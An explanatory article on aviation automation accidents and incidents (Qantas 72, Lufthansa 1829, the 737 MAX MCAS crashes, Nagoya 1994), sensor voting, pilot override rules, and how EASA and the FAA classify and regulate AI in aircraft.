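| 1.2 seconds | 50° (second spike) | 26° (average of 50° and 2°) |

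An angle of 26° is far above the stall angle, so the computers pushed the nose down. Always using the middle of the three readings would have prevented this, because the middle of 50°, 2° and 2° is 2°.

At 12:40 p.m. local time, unit 1 began sending spikes in all its measurements. The autopilot disconnected 2 seconds later, and the captain took the controls. He received stall and overspeed warnings, though the aircraft was not close to either condition. The speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, so he flew using the first officer's display and the standby instruments. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls.

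Two minutes after the spikes began, the aircraft suddenly pitched to 8.4° nose-down. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about 2 seconds. It lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again, to 3.5°, and lost 400 feet. The controls again did not respond for at least 2 seconds.

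The nose-down command in the first upset lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, 12 of these people seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. Losing 690 feet is harmless at 37,000 feet, so a designer who considered only the loss of height would badly underestimate how dangerous this false activation was.

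After the second pitch-down, the flight controls changed to alternate law, which removed the angle-of-attack protection. The crew could not know that the danger had probably passed. Fault messages kept replacing one another on the display, and the crew could not silence the false warnings. The pilots called the airline's engineers by satellite telephone and turned off one flight control computer at their suggestion, but the warnings continued. The captain flew a cautious descent by hand and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first upset.

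The data unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that the altitude, for example, could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit marked its faulty attitude data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid. The investigators could not establish what started the fault. They considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but had too little evidence to tell.

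Airbus redesigned the filter afterwards. The ATSB concluded that the old one had met the certification standard, because it had caused only one such event in over 28 million flight hours and was very unlikely to cause anything worse. But a single event in that many hours is also consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 6 million hours.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

On the Qantas flight, two of the three units were correct, so better voting would have been enough to exclude the third. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao had only one correct angle-of-attack vane. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigators, the other two froze at about 4.5° about eight minutes after take-off.

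A reading of 4.5° was harmless at first. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the software lowers its limit as the aircraft speeds up. When the copilot disconnected the autopilot at 8:03 a.m., the limit had dropped to 4.2°, and the computers began lowering the nose.

Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle and ends the activation. On this flight, the readings were frozen, so the computers kept pushing the nose down. The copilot pulled the sidestick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled all the way back, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet. He then had to keep pulling to hold it level.

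The computers had been using only sensors 1 and 2, the frozen ones. About a minute after the descent began, they rejected sensor 3 because its reading was too far from the average. Suppose the frozen sensors both read 4.5° and the correct one reads 1.5°. The average is 3.5°. Each false reading is 1° from it and the correct reading is 2° from it, so comparing each reading with the average rejects the correct one first. Using the middle reading instead wouldn't help, because it is one of the false readings.

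The crew found no procedure for this situation in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested turning off data unit 3 if necessary. The crew did this, but it had no effect, so they turned the unit back on. After looking at the angles, the technicians realised that the first two sensors might be frozen and suggested turning off unit 2. Turning it off changed the aircraft to alternate law and ended the nose-down command 55 minutes after it had begun. Nobody was hurt.

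A crew closer to the ground would have had less than 55 minutes to respond. Airbus warned operators in December 2014 that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Its temporary procedure told pilots to turn off two of the three data units to disable the protection. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure let pilots quickly override a hard limit, but only if they recognised the fault.

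The same kind of fault can also keep the protection from acting when it should. In November 2008, water left from rinsing an A320 three days earlier froze two of its three angle-of-attack sensors at a low angle, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The protection did not activate when the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard.

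### The probability of a shared failure

Voting among sensors is very effective if they fail independently, but much less so if one cause can affect several of them. If each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false high angle on a flight, automation that relies on one sensor would act wrongly about 100 times per million flights.

If the automation acts only when two sensors both read high, and their failures are independent, the chance of a false action is:

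1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as ice. The chance of a shared failure is:

5% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 200,000

| Arrangement | False actions per million flights, independent failures | False actions per million flights, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 |
| Two sensors that must agree | 0.01 | 5 |
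| Any two of three sensors must agree | 0.03 | 5 |

Two sensors are 20 times safer than one, but a designer who assumed they fail independently would underestimate the danger by a factor of 500. A third sensor of the same type doesn't help, because the shared cause affects it too.

Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from 5% to 2.5%, would halve the number of false actions, while halving the other 95% of failures would barely change it. The designer should therefore look for a source of information that fails for different reasons, such as an angle calculated from the aircraft's speed and motion instead of measured by another vane.

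Requiring two sensors to agree also means that a failure of either one can prevent a necessary action, so the automation is unavailable on about 2 flights in 10,000. This is acceptable if the aircraft seldom needs the action and the pilot can manage without it.

### What MCAS was for

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had almost none of these defences when the 737 MAX entered service. The MAX was an update of an older 737, with larger engines in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing added MCAS to reduce this tendency and improve handling.

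MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that tilts as a whole. Pilots normally adjust its angle to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough nose-down, a pilot may not be able to compensate by pulling on the column.

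MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It activated when the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on a given flight and did not compare its readings with the other's.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version required a high load factor as well as a high angle of attack, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone couldn't trigger it. It could also move the stabiliser by only about 0.6°. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near the stall at low speed. A slow aircraft can approach a stall at about 1 g, so Boeing removed the load-factor condition. The tail surfaces are also less effective at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on stabiliser movement to about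 2.5°.

The change removed a plausibility check and quadrupled the authority of a system that relied on one sensor. Boeing retested the hazard in a simulator and kept its severity rating.

The 2.5° limit applied to each activation separately. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A pilot who reversed 90% of each 2.5° movement would be left with 0.25° each time. After ten activations, the stabiliser would be 2.5° out of position, the same as after one full activation with no correction.

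### Lion Air flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed on 29 October 2018 had the same fault on its previous flight, when its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° too high. The captain's stick shaker activated at lift-off and continued for the whole flight, and the left and right speed and altitude readings differed. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds.

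The crew on that earlier flight countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude alerts to an engineer but seems not to have mentioned the automatic trim.

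The next crew had the same fault and didn't use the cutout switches. They countered the first two MCAS activations with the trim switches, then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

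The previous crew's success shows that pilots could recover from the failure, but it took them several activations to find the cause, and the accident crew never did. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so neither crew knew that software was moving the stabiliser in response to a false angle. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted a nose-down trim command. Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

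### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered flight manual changes that told pilots how to recognise the fault. Pilots who recognised it had to turn off the trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The order made the pilot's override the main defence against another false activation.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, about 59° more than the right one. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain partly countered the trim, and 5 seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

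Cutting off the trim stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in the wrong position. The captain had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, which is much harder at high speed, and said it wasn't working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again. The aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

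### What Boeing assumed about pilots

During certification, Boeing rated a false MCAS activation "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strong the other defences have to be. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser's movement easily, immediately act to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure if the movement continued.

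The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make assumptions like these, and its usual response times add up to 4 seconds. MCAS took about 9 seconds to move the stabiliser by 2.5°, so a pilot who responded after 4 seconds would have stopped it at about 1.1°. The Ethiopian captain began countering the first activation about 12 seconds after it started, when the movement was already complete.

Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false angle of attack that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no alerts about disagreeing speeds or altitudes. The accident crews had all of these, starting before MCAS first activated. The stick shaker would have indicated that the aircraft was about to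 stall, which is a reason to lower the nose.

The procedure also fitted MCAS badly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switches, then started again 5 seconds later. A pilot could easily think that each correction had solved the problem.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It noted that the pilots on all three flights had responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. It recommended that manufacturers test the whole set of alerts a fault can produce, and that the FAA require displays that help pilots find the most urgent action.

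The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that criticised the FAA's assumed response times, recommends in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) removing hazards through design and relying as little as possible on the pilot's response. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication had kept people from noticing the consequences as MCAS changed from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The panel also found that the FAA had followed its process for approving changes to an existing aircraft. That process mainly covered the changed parts and did not adequately assess how they worked together or affected the crew.

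The panel's principle is a better lesson from MCAS than the need for realistic tests, which Congress later required. Such tests might have shown Boeing that pilots responded too slowly, but comparing the two sensors would have prevented both crashes without requiring pilots to respond quickly.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS and related procedures.

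| Defence | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Several sensors | Used one of the two angle-of-attack sensors | Uses both |
| Voting | Did not compare the sensors | Switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Plausibility checks | Acted on a reading of 74.5° | Rejects such a reading if the other sensor disagrees, and the flight control computers check each other's trim commands |
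| Limits on control movement | Up to about 2.5° each time, with no limit on the total | Can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to control the aircraft with the column alone |
| Limits on repetition | Could activate again 5 seconds after the pilot trimmed | Activates only once each time the angle becomes high |
| Pilot override | Pilots could use the trim and cutout switches, but did not know about MCAS | The same switches, with simulator training, revised checklists and a working alert when the sensors disagree |

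On both accident flights, the sensors differed by far more than 5.5°, so the new comparison would have switched MCAS off before it moved the stabiliser. Losing MCAS adds little risk, because the aircraft seldom needs it. If sensors disagree on 2 flights in 10,000 and the aircraft needs MCAS on 1 in 100,000, both happen on 1 flight in 500 million.

Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, and both can agree on a false angle, as on the Lufthansa flight. The limits on movement and repetition are valuable because they don't depend on the sensors. If both vanes froze at a high angle, MCAS would activate once and the pilot could still hold the nose up with the column.

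The redesign does less about the confusing alerts. A false angle-of-attack reading can still set off the stick shaker and make the displayed airspeeds disagree. In December 2022, Congress ordered Boeing to add another angle-of-attack source, calculated from other measurements, and a way to silence false stall warnings. The calculated angle should also help when a single cause, such as ice, affects more than one vane, because ice on the vanes wouldn't affect it in the same way.

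### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

Accurate sensors don't protect an aircraft if a computer corrupts the data after receiving it. Airbus suspects that this happened on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the investigators' summary in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

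The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch-down itself, so pilot override played little part. BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably occurred while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, which move the main control surfaces. If so, the backup worked, but too slowly to prevent injuries.

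Four weeks later, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, Airbus told airlines that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data used by the flight controls. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that the warning covered around 6,000 aircraft. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. EASA (2026) warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft's structure than it can withstand.

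The correction mostly meant undoing a recent software update. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that this took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines had to make the change before an affected aircraft's next normal flight. This seems a reasonable response to a single incident, since a few hours of disruption per aircraft is minor compared with even a slight chance of structural failure. The FAA published the American order as a formal rule in January, in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

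The NTSB has not confirmed Airbus's explanation that solar radiation was the cause. Its investigation was still open in August 2026, according to NTSB Reports, an independent copy of the board's records. The NTSB's summary cites Airbus's concern about the computer's software design as a possible factor and doesn't mention radiation. Investigators examined the computers at their manufacturer in France and sent other parts away for testing.

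## Override, notification and the rules on final authority

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had an override for MCAS and apparently used it, but they still lost the aircraft. An override works only if four things go right:

1. The pilot notices that the automation has acted.
2. The pilot knows how to stop it.
3. The pilot has enough strength and time to stop it.
4. Stopping it doesn't create a new problem.

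The Ethiopian crew faced the fourth problem, because cutting off the trim left the stabiliser in the wrong position. The Scandinavian captain didn't know that a function was advancing his throttles, the Lufthansa crew took 55 minutes to work out how to stop the nose-down command, and the pilots at Bilbao had no time to switch anything off.

Suppose 95% of pilots notice a false action, 90% of those know how to stop it, 80% of those stop it in time, and 95% of those avoid causing a new problem. Multiplying these invented figures, the override works only 65% of the time. Raising the share who stop the action in time from 80% to 95% would increase that to 77%, while having every pilot notice the action would increase it only to 68%.

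### The override at Nagoya

China Airlines flight 140, the A300 in Gawron's example, was approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain told him to disengage the mode and push the nose down, but the mode stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilots.

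The first officer's push moved the elevators nose-down. The autopilot was set to climb, so it tilted the whole stabiliser nose-up, from about 5° to more than 12°. The two movements largely cancelled out at first, which hid how far out of trim the aircraft was. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft was now slow, so its stall protection applied full thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over but could not hold the nose down, and it rose to more than 50°. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

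The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot at any moment with a button on the control wheel. Instead they pushed on the column, the natural way to lower the nose, but in go-around mode this didn't disconnect the autopilot. Ten months earlier, Airbus had recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard enough. China Airlines had planned to install it when the computers next needed repair. The Japanese investigators also criticised the lack of a direct warning that the aircraft was badly out of trim.

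An override should respond to what a surprised pilot is likely to do. *SE032*, a set of safety recommendations on autopilot design, calls for autopilots to yield to significant force on the controls and for the crew to be told when the aircraft's response differs greatly from the autopilot's command.

An override that responds to force can operate by accident. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were trying to fix a landing-gear light near Miami when one of them apparently nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent into the Everglades, and 101 people died. An autopilot with this kind of override therefore has to make it obvious when the override has operated.

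### What the rules require

American and European rules deal separately with the pilot's authority and with the design of the aircraft.

| Subject | American rule | Operative words | European counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 14 CFR 91.3 | The commanding pilot has "final authority" over how the aircraft is flown and answers directly for it | SERA.2010 and SERA.2015 |
| Autopilot override | 14 CFR 25.1329 | No "potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override force" | CS 25.1329 |
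| Alerts | 14 CFR 25.1322 | "Readily and easily detectable and intelligible" | CS 25.1322 |
| Design for human error | 14 CFR 25.1302 | Equipment must "enable the flightcrew to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task" | CS 25.1302 |

The European design standards use the same section numbers and nearly the same wording. The European rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers a flight on autopilot.

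The rule on autopilots used to be weaker. An archived version, the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", which the A300's button arguably let them do. The FAA revised the rule in 2006 in response to two NTSB recommendations, bringing it closer to European practice, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006).

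The current text, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a disengagement button on each control wheel. If the crew apply force to the controls without pressing it, the autopilot must not create a hazard. The same applies to the automatic thrust system when the crew move the thrust levers, and moving them must not take excessive force. The American rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, explicitly requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

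These protections have a large gap. Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance, meaning the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, and the FAA's guidance extends to their interactions with trim and stability functions. But envelope protection and MCAS operate when the pilot is flying by hand, so the rule's ban on hazards from an override force doesn't apply to them in the same way. The pilot may therefore have a clearer right to overpower an autopilot than to overpower software that opposes a manual command.

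The general rule on design for human error does cover such software. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, quote its requirement that equipment behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way. Pilots could hardly have predicted what MCAS would do, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. A requirement this broad is useful for hazards nobody has listed, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the manufacturer and the regulator.

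### Telling the pilot what the automation has done

The autopilot rule requires that each pilot get a visual and an audible warning, distinct from every other cockpit warning, when the autopilot disengages. For a change of mode, it requires only an indication that both pilots can see, and the position of a switch doesn't count as one. At Nagoya, the display showed go-around mode, but the crew acted as though they could still continue the landing.

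A sound for every automatic action would soon become a nuisance. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues tested different kinds of notification with four professional pilots in a simulator (*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, 2026). In the scenario, one pilot was incapacitated and the system worked through a checklist for an engine with overheating oil. It displayed each action with a countdown, usually 5 to 10 seconds, so that the remaining pilot could stop it.

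The pilots disliked spoken narration of the system's actions, mainly because it could mask other sounds and delay urgent tasks. They also considered turning off an engine's master switch too significant to leave to the system alone. Four pilots are too few to show which form of notification works best, but their objection to narration is plausible and suggests saving sound for actions the pilot may need to stop immediately.

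The rule on alerts reserves warnings for conditions that need an immediate response and cautions for those that need a later one. Both must reach the pilot through at least two senses. It seems safer to announce any forceful automatic action as a warning, even though one that has already solved the problem needs no immediate response and could be announced quietly. If the system acted by mistake, the pilot has to respond immediately, and the designer can't know in advance which actions will be mistakes.

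### The pilots' case for instant override

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants pilots to have a broader right to intervene than the rules give them. Its paper *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) covers every system that can move the flight controls or change thrust, in manual flight as well as on autopilot. IFALPA argues that pilots should be able to take full control without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength" and, if a system reconfigures itself wrongly, undo the change immediately. In its summary of the paper, IFALPA says pilots must be able to override or disengage these systems "instantly".

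The autopilot rule also uses the phrase about skill, alertness and strength, to limit how badly the aircraft may be disturbed when the automation disengages. IFALPA applies it to taking control at any time. The Lufthansa crew's override clearly failed this standard. An A320's hard limits would probably fail it too, unless switching off flight control computers counts as simple and intuitive.

IFALPA's strongest argument is that designers can't foresee everything. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A crew that has to improvise may need to stop automation that would help in any emergency the designers had considered. The figures come only from incidents that ended well, so they don't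 measure how often improvising fails.

### When the pilot overrides a correct action

An instant override also makes it easy for a confused pilot to defeat a correct action, as the Colgan and Trident crews did with their stick pushers. Both crews had the authority they needed but misunderstood what was happening, so a stronger right to override would not have helped them.

Suppose that automation acts 1,000 times, 900 times correctly and 100 times falsely. Pilots stop 65% of the false actions, as in the earlier example, and 5% of the correct ones. The override then prevents 65 false actions and cancels 45 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a false action does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as cancelling a correct one. If startled pilots cancel 20% of the correct actions, the override cancels 180 of them and is worthwhile only if a false action does more than about 2.8 times as much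 harm.

When an override is easier to use, pilots tend to cancel more actions, both false and correct. Helping them understand why the automation acted should lead them to cancel more false actions and fewer correct ones. If clear information reduced the share of correct actions cancelled from 5% to 1%, the override would be worthwhile even if a false action did only 0.14 times as much harm as cancelling a correct one. IFALPA also asks for clear status displays and better training, which may do more for safety than the instant override.

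A designer can also make the override easier in the safer direction. Auto GCAS lets the pilot pull harder than the automatic recovery does, and pulling harder rarely does harm near the ground. Stopping the recovery could require a separate, deliberate action, such as pressing a button that a pilot would not grip by instinct. The extra step would cause a dangerous delay if the system had activated by mistake, so this arrangement suits systems that activate falsely much less often than pilots become disoriented.

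### Authority without responsibility

Pritchett thinks the rules misallocate responsibility. In a talk reported by Aerospace America, she argued that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. Under section 91.3, the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, remains responsible however much of the flying the automation does.

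Neogi and colleagues call it an authority–responsibility mismatch when one agent is authorised to do something and another is responsible for the result. The responsible person then has to monitor the other agent, which adds work. For example, an electric air taxi might switch to an automatic hover mode as it slows down. The pilot no longer has to control the hover but has to monitor whether the mode is working, perhaps with less awareness of what the aircraft is about to do.

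Pritchett cites a 1951 report to the National Research Council as evidence that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues point out that this finding was about *passive* monitoring. People may monitor much better when they have an active task and useful information, so poor design could be part of the problem. This weakens the claim that supervising automation is hopeless, but better monitoring doesn't help when an action finishes before even an attentive pilot can respond.

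Whether a pilot can fairly be held responsible for an action the automation takes without waiting depends on what "responsible" means. It can mean having a duty to look after the flight. A pilot can reasonably have this duty even when some of the automation is too fast to supervise, because somebody still has to decide whether to take off with a faulty system, when to arm the automation, and what to do after it acts. Without this duty, there could be nobody aboard who is clearly obliged to deal with the consequences.

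Being responsible can also mean deserving blame when something goes wrong. Pilots deserve blame only for harm they could have prevented. On the Qantas flight, the captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft didn't respond in time. More skill or vigilance would not have kept the unbelted passengers in their seats, so he doesn't deserve blame for their injuries.

One fair way to assign responsibility is to compare the time left before the harm with the time surprised pilots need to respond. If most pilots would be too late, the manufacturer should be responsible for the automatic action and the regulator for approving it. The pilot should still be responsible for earlier choices. For example, an F-16 pilot who flies recklessly low can be held responsible for the dive that triggers Auto GCAS, but not for the system pulling up by mistake in level flight.

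Courts can already divide responsibility in roughly this way. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian flight 302, in an agreement that did not blame the pilots. Section 91.3 did not prevent this, because the pilot's duty to the regulator doesn't determine who pays for a defective design. But lawsuits come years after a crash, and a pilot may lose a licence or a reputation long before then.

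Pritchett would rather change the automation so that it announces what it is doing and why, recognises when it is reaching its limits, and asks for help. This would make monitoring fairer in a slow emergency, such as a fuel leak during cruise. It would help much less in a ground-collision recovery, because there is no time to ask the pilot for help.

### How EASA classifies artificial intelligence

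Responsibility is harder to assign when software has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. EASA sorts such systems into levels, mainly by the role left to the human, and describes these levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, explains the sublevels.

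| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Doesn't interact with it directly |
| 1, assistance | Improves what the human perceives (1A) or helps with a decision (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2, teaming | Decides and acts automatically, either to help with the human's goal (2A) or in pursuit of a shared one (2B) | Oversees the system and can override it at any time |
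| 3, advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A) or has no role (3B) |

Level 2 covers several arrangements that the ten-level scale separates. A system that waits for confirmation, one that allows time for a veto and one that acts immediately could all belong there if a human oversees them. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026), from a European research project, describes a cautious design within this range. Its assistant either asks the controller to confirm an action or starts the action and allows a veto. It handles only routine tasks, and the controller still keeps aircraft apart.

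The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on whether a human can oversee the system in practice. Suppose a manufacturer built a version of Auto GCAS that used machine learning. The pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery suggests Level 2. But the system would act with less than a second left, so the pilot could hardly oversee its decision to start, and Level 3 may fit better. If an override button were enough for Level 2, manufacturers could use the lower level for automation that nobody can actually supervise.

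EASA tells regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor, covers automated decisions more generally and similarly warns against assuming that human operators will inevitably detect anomalies.

### EASA's 2025 proposal and 2026 guidance

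In November 2025, EASA proposed NPA 2025-07, its first detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists human factors among the proposal's subjects and reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

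EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 14 of the act requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

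An aircraft in flight cannot halt in a safe state. Stopping the automation hands control to someone who may be surprised or unconscious. A useful aviation version of Article 14 would therefore require a safe handover or a reliable backup, as well as a way to stop the system. The act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but aviation rules must take its requirements into account, which gives EASA some room to adapt them.

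In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence and took comments until 12 August. The paper is guidance, not law, and the new issue extends up to Level 3, where the human may be elsewhere or not present at all.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the guidance offers two substitutes for a pilot who watches continuously. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This depends on the system detecting its own failure, which Pritchett says most automation can't do. With delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the automation instead. This resembles run-time assurance and would be more convincing for fast hazards, because a simple monitor can act in time. It protects against a false action only if the monitor doesn't rely on the same sensors as the automation.

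The guidance also allows credit for the accidents a system prevents. If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures. This fits the expected-value criterion, which counts missed hazards as well as false actions. But a manufacturer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much service experience, and would have an incentive to estimate it generously.

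In a joint paper reported by African Pilot (2026), the pilots' groups IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association accept artificial intelligence only as a support tool, with humans keeping command and making final decisions. That position would allow Level 1 and rule out Level 3. It would also make much of Level 2 difficult to allow, because Level 2 systems can make some decisions themselves.

### The FAA's approach

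The FAA's 2024 roadmap on assuring the safety of artificial intelligence mainly distinguishes software that finished learning before it entered service from software that keeps learning in flight. EASA instead ranks systems by the human's role. The FAA prefers to start with low-risk uses and fit them into existing certification rules where possible. It also discourages people from describing the software as if it were a person, because this can obscure which humans are accountable.

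The FAA's distinction between fixed and learning systems is useful for testing, since engineers can test a fixed system before it is approved, but one that keeps learning may behave differently afterward. EASA's levels are more useful for deciding who has authority. A fixed neural network could suggest a climb or fly it without waiting for the pilot, and both uses would fall in the same group under the FAA's distinction.

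Relying on existing rules also has a weakness because, as Neogi and colleagues observe, those rules assume that the aircraft is a tool and that its pilots are responsible for its safe operation. Manufacturers' safety assessments also make assumptions about how crews will respond to failures, but the industry has no well-established document on how to validate those assumptions. After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address the problem, and one of their subcommittees has begun drafting reports.

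### What regulators have certified

No regulator appears to have certified an airborne system that uses machine learning at Level 2 or 3. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might be alerts about running off the end of a runway, followed by detection of other aircraft. Both would normally be Level 1, because the pilot decides what to do. EASA was already applying its guidance to certification projects in 2023, through special conditions like those for Airbus's envelope protection.

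Conventional software has much more authority than this in certified aircraft. Garmin's Autoland selects an airport and lands without any pilot, which fits the description of Level 3, but it apparently follows rules that engineers wrote, so EASA's levels don't apply to it, just as they didn't apply to MCAS. EASA's question about whether the human's expected role is realistic would be just as useful for these systems, because a pilot has no more time to override a false action when it comes from a rule an engineer wrote.
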